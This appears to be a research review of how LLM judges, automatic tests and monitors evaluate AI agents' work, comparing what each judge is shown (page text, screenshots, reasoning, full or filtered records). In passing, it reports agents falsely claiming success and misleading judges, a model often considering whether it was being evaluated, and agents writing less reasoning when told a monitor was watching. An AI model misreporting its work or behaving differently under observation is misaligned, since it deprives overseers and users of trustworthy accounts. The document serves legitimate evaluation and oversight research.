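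Comparisons of different views also assume that the record stays the same whoever reads it, and that assumption is becoming less safe. In 96 per cent of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. An experiment that replays old records to a new monitor cannot measure this effect. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

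### Page text, screenshots or both

Designers of judges for web agents face a similar choice of inputs. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 records of agents using shopping sites, forums and workplace software. Six experts marked whether each attempt succeeded and whether it had side effects, such as buying things the user hadn't asked for. The researchers gave a judge, GPT-4o mini, the agent's actions and reasoning, together with different views of the final page.

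| View of the final page | Success: precision | Success: recall | Success: F1 | Side effects: precision | Side effects: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page text and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6 | 6.5% | 31.9% |
| Page text only | 61.5% | 86.1% | **71.7** | 7.2% | 70.8% |
| Screenshot only | **64.5%** | 78.3% | 70.8 | 6.6% | 31.9% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7 | 7.2% | 76.4% |

Precision falls when the judge marks failures as successes, and recall falls when it misses real successes. F1 is an average of the two that drops sharply if either is low. Giving the judge a view of the final page clearly helped, but adding a second view did not help further. Lù and colleagues conclude that more information "distracts rather than assists the judge". These numbers are limited evidence for that, because the three F1 scores with a view of the page are within about a point of each other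 and come from one small model.

The side-effect results are more worrying, because more than nine in ten of the judge's warnings were false, with or without a screenshot. Dividing recall by precision shows that the judge flagged about ten times as many attempts as really had side effects without a screenshot, and about five times as many with one. The screenshot therefore led to fewer warnings but didn't make them more reliable. A reward based on this judge would give some guidance about success but almost none about side effects.

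Some of the errors occurred because judges believed the agent's own account. In one case, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and said it was the right one, and the judge believed it. A judge that can check the screen can easily avoid this error. In another case, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter but said it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its reasoning. This error is harder to excuse because the failed attempts were also in the record.

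### How many screenshots a judge can use

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, varied the inputs more systematically, using 931 records of agents that operate phone apps. A judge based on GPT-5-mini agreed with people on 83.8 per cent of attempts when it saw only the last screenshot, and on 90.8 per cent when it saw 48 screenshots from across the attempt. Judges that rely on the last screen can miss a task that the agent completed earlier and then navigated away from. This was the most common cause of the errors shared by nearly all the purpose-built judges using GPT-5-mini, accounting for 12 of 48.

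More screenshots did not always help. The researchers kept the total number of pixels constant, so each extra image made all of them blurrier. Accuracy was almost the same with 12 sharp screenshots (90.3 per cent) as with 48 less sharp ones (90.8 per cent), but it fell to 86.7 per cent with 192 tiny ones because the extra images came at the expense of detail that the judge needed.

With three sharp screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning raised the GPT-5-mini judge's accuracy from 87.3 to 88.9 per cent. Adding the text of the interface instead lowered it to 86.9, and adding both raised it to 90.1. The accuracy of a judge based on Qwen2.5-VL stayed between 84.0 and 84.3 per cent in all these conditions. The agent's reasoning had misled judges of web agents, but on average it did no harm here. This may be because the judge could compare the agent's claims with several images. These agents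 had also never trained against the judge, so training had given them no incentive to write persuasively.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that extra material can distract a judge. The judge always saw the one screenshot that settled whether an attempt had succeeded. Adding other screenshots from the same attempt lowered its F1, and adding more lowered it further. Random-noise images that took up just as much of the input did not lower F1, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. The other screenshots looked relevant, and the judge apparently gave too little weight to the decisive one.

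Their own judge, SeekJudge, tries to avoid this by looking at the record a little at a time:

1. One component reads the screenshots before and after each step and writes a few lines about what changed.
2. Another identifies which button or field each click hit.
3. A third reads the resulting timeline. If it can't decide, it picks one screenshot and asks a specific question about it.
4. A fourth answers that question from that screenshot alone. The last two steps can repeat up to eight times.

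On a difficult set of 278 attempts, the judge's F1 for success was 72.6 when it had only the written timeline and 74.9 when it could also ask about screenshots. The benefit was larger for finding individual mistaken steps, where F1 rose from 38.7 to 45.7. A summary may leave out an important detail, so it helps if the judge can return to the original. *AgentHorizon* (2026) compares the same two approaches on 1,373 longer records. Its "direct judge" receives a fixed version of the whole record at once, while its "agentic judge" uses tools to choose what to inspect.

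### Test suites as judges with a narrow view

Automatic tests use even less information than a judge with one screenshot. They run a program, compare some results with the expected ones, and check nothing else about the code. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, grades AI-written fixes this way.

To find out what such tests miss, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers worked on three of the projects in the benchmark, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68 per cent of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its fixes merged would score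 50 per cent.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than with the tests, and the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the fixes that passed. They gave three main reasons:

- **Code quality:** the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the fix solved the problem but broke other code.
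- **Core functionality:** the fix had bugs or didn't solve the reported problem at all.

Tests rarely try to measure the first of these, but the other two concern whether the software works. Tests are meant to check that, so these were too narrow even for their own purpose.

An earlier METR comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, with METR staff as reviewers. Its results aren't directly comparable with the later study's because its tasks were much harder. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

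The later study does not show that training on tests made the code worse. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure. Such a quality can therefore improve if something else in training favours it or if it tends to come with general ability. METR notes that the agents had a single attempt with no feedback, unlike most human developers, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so the size of the gap may have changed.

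Maintainers' judgements would make an expensive and rather noisy reward. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted, although on average they rated the human fixes as 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable. Their wider view means that their judgements reflect matters of taste as well as real defects.

The tests in METR's study erred mostly by accepting bad work. In a small check of 27 problems, they rejected a valid fix for only one. Automatic checks of web agents tend to err by rejecting good work. One task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The check accepted only the words "Acadia National Park", so it failed an agent that answered in a full sentence. Across the records of Lù and colleagues, such checks recognised 55.9 per cent of real successes, and 83.8 per cent of the attempts they passed were real successes.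 On one group of tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 42.3 per cent according to experts, 25.6 per cent by the automatic checks and 50.0 per cent by a language model judge.

Two studies compared agents trained on automatic checks with agents trained on a judge's verdicts, and they got opposite results. In the phone study, an agent trained on automatic checks succeeded on 54.6 per cent of the easier tasks, compared with 45.4 per cent for an agent trained with the best language model judge. Wan and colleagues found that agents trained on SeekJudge's scores had a success rate on new tasks 3.3 percentage points higher than those trained on automatic checks, with a standard error of 1.15 points. The judges in the phone study returned only success or failure, whereas SeekJudge also gave partial credit and graded each step, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study trained agents on the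 same judge with different amounts of the record, so neither isolates the effect of what the judge sees.

### Complete records and filtered ones

The case for a complete record is strongest when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Whoever filters a record has to decide what is relevant, usually by referring to the task, and may remove evidence of side effects, which are by definition not part of the task. A complete record is therefore necessary for catching unexpected harm, but current judges overlook much of what it contains. The small trained version of SeekJudge reached an F1 of 74.2 for success, not far below a human expert's 82.2 on the same difficult set. It found only 33.1 per cent of the mistaken steps, even though its timeline covers every step.

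Filtering the record keeps a judge's requests small. For an attempt with 52 images, SeekJudge's largest single request contained about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 and 80,000 for two other judges. Wan and colleagues estimate that the judge with the 80,000-token request would run out of room at about 90 images. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) ran into the same limit when comparing several attempts at once, because its screenshot-only judge had room for just 50/N images from each of N attempts. Using more tokens does not guarantee better verdicts. In the phone study, the simple judge with 48 small screenshots used 3,500 tokens per attempt and was as accurate as a purpose-built one that used 21,900. However, the best judge on SeekJudge's difficult set was a general coding agent that could explore the record freely. It reached an F1 of 77.9 but cost about a hundred times as much.

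Privacy is another reason to show a judge less, though these experiments could not measure it. The phone study used simulated devices without any real user's data. On a real phone, screenshots taken for a judge could include private messages or bank details unrelated to the task. Filtering protects the user only if it happens before anyone else receives the images. SeekJudge's filtering would not help much, because one of its components reads every screenshot to write the timeline.

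The agent also chooses what it writes, so its words can mislead a judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that judges have to screen out records that are fluent but misrepresent what happened. Removing the agent's reasoning would protect a judge from false claims of success, but a monitor that looks for bad intentions needs that reasoning. A sensible compromise is to give success judges the actions and screenshots first, then have them check the agent's claims against that evidence. Monitors whose verdicts don't affect training can still receive the full record.

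None of this helps with activity that no monitor examines. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps in coverage. OpenAI said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.
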